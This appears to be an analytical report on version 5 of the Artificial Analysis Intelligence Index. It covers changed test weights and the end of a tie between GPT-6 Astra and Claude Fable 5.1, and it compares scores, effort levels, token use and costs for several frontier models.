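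| Evaluation | Weight | Gain over GPT-6 Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 12 points | 1.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 8 points | 0.8 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 4 points (about 80 Elo) | 0.6 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 6 points | 0.6 |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 6 points | 0.3 |
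| **Sum** | **70%** | | **4.5** |

GPT-6.1 Sol's published gain was 4 points, so it probably made little progress on the other 30% of the index. Its hallucination rate fell to 54%, close to Astra's 51%. For version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis gives the same Elo conversion for AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, which makes it more likely that one rule applied to both tests at the time of the tie.

### What version 5 changed

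Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the Intelligence Index on October 27. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. The freed weight went to two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which each count for 15% of the index.

FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, a company that builds AI agents for programming. Its 132 tasks require changes to real open-source projects. Tests and a language model with a rubric grade each attempt, and the grade is meant to reflect whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Some checks are blocking, and an attempt that fails any of them scores zero. Cognition keeps the tasks private.

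Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 public tasks in which a model carries out scientific research on the command line. An attempt passes only if it passes every test, as in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times in both new evaluations.

Three older tests changed as well. HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge, replaced the full Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and no longer includes the public ones or those that had become too easy. CritPt now counts only the 40 harder problems of its revised version, in which models can run code.

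The table shows the new weights with Astra's results and the best score on each test at launch:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Private tasks or answers | Astra | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes | missing | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1,812 Elo |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | missing | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | No | missing | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
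| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | 42% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | missing | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 63% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes | 72% (high effort) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Yes | missing | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 (correct minus wrong answers) |
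| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 64% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

The private share rose from 45% to 60%, mainly because of FrontierCode. Language models now grade all or part of the tests that make up 60% of the weight, down from 65% in version 4.3.

### The end of the tie

Opus 5.5 came first on version 5 with 58, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, all at max effort. Fable 5.1 scored 49 at max and 50 at xhigh. Astra had earlier tied with Fable 5.1 but now led it by eight points at max, or by seven with each model at its best setting.

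A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The standard error of the gap between two models on version 5 is roughly 1.1 to 2.1 points, calculated the same way as for version 4.3 and again without AA-Briefcase. The upper end is higher than before because the new tests have few tasks but a lot of weight. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra could easily be luck.

Some of the eight points can be traced to individual tests. In OpenAI's launch post, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 12.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis found a similar gap, it is worth 1.8 index points. Astra's four-point lead on HLE-Diamond (64% against 60%) adds 0.4. On the tests that stayed in the index, apart from AA-Briefcase, Astra would be ahead by about 1.9 points if the differences from September still held. These figures add up to

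1.8 + 0.4 + 1.9 = 4.1 points

The other four points or so must come from FrontierCode and CritPt, which together make up 25% of the index. Astra's average lead on those two would then be about 16 percentage points, or more if Fable 5.1 was still ahead on AA-Briefcase. This is a rough estimate, since rounding alone could move it by four points either way.

The removals also helped Astra, because Fable 5.1 had been ahead of it on SciCode and very probably on GDPval-AA, which together had made up a fifth of the index. Fable 5.1's safety classifiers may also have lowered its score, if they sent more of the work on scientific tasks to its weaker fallback models, but the share of fallback answers on version 5 is not available.

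The changes in version 5 may reflect more weight on difficult science and programming tasks, which separate the strongest models from the rest. GLM-5.3, for example, fell from 44 on version 4.3 to 32 on version 5. This is a simpler explanation than a shift toward OpenAI's strengths, a suspicion that Terminal-Bench-Science could revive because it was among OpenAI's headline results for Astra, like the two tests that had produced the tie. An Anthropic model led version 5 and had the best score on FrontierCode, the other new test.

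Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 that tracks models on one continuous scale. This addresses the complaint that frequent revisions make trends in the Intelligence Index hard to see.

### Effort levels on version 5

The effort level makes more difference on version 5 than it did before. In the table, the minutes per task and the output tokens are for Astra on version 5:

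| Effort level | Astra: 4.3.2 | Astra: 5 | Minutes per task | Output tokens, full run | Fable 5.1: 4.3.2 | Fable 5.1: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 46 | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | 47 | 38 |
| medium | 50 | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | 49 | 43 |
| high | 51 | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | 51 | 47 |
| xhigh | 52 | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | 53 | 50 |
| max | 53 | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | 53 | 49 |

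The gap between Astra's lowest and highest scores doubled from 7 to 14 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low and 58 at max, which cost ten times as much. Models probably benefit more from extra reasoning on harder tasks.

Astra at medium, its default setting, scored higher than Fable 5.1 at any setting. Going from xhigh to max added two points but doubled the time per task, so high effort seems the better choice for most demanding work.

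Astra cost $6.24 per task at max, compared with $13.04 for Fable 5.1, $10.04 for Opus 5.5 and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It still cost about half as much as Fable 5.1 and now scored much higher, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored within two points of Astra at a fifth of the cost.

The time per task at max had more than doubled, from 8.75 minutes in September to 19.2 minutes. At the late November speed of 45 tokens per second, that is enough time for about 52,000 output tokens, nearly twice the 27,000 that Astra used per task on version 4.3. The total for a full run still fell slightly, from 60 million to 54.3 million tokens, because version 5 has only about 6,250 attempts. Most of the attempts it dropped were short questions from AA-Omniscience.

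### Astra's successor and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports that it scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, or about 62. Its token prices are 20% lower, at $8 for input and $40 for output, and cache reads cost $0.40 instead of $1.00. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for customers' hardest projects.

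The new model was no better than GPT-6 Astra on the Coding Agent Index. It may also guess more often, since its hallucination rate at max was 59%, compared with Astra's 51% in September. But the questions changed in between, which could explain part of the difference.

GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, scored 57. It matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, or roughly $0.94.

Claude Fable 5.2 was already ahead of both. It scored 65 at max effort on version 5.0.1, a minor update, and was apparently still in first place in early December. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44.1 minutes per task, more than four times GPT-6 Astra's cost and more than twice its time. Claude Fable 5.2 has a lower list price, but it generated 275 million output tokens in a full run, five times as many as GPT-6 Astra.

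Fable 5.2's 65 is not comparable with the 66 that Fable 5.1 scored on version 4.1.1. On version 5, Fable 5.1 reached only 50.

By mid-November, GPT-6 Astra was in joint fifth place at best, behind Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Opus 5.5, which by then scored 59. Artificial Analysis now labels GPT-6 Astra deprecated and suggests GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The model is still available through three API providers, and the label doesn't mean that OpenAI has withdrawn it. Artificial Analysis now measures its performance every 18 hours instead of every 6.
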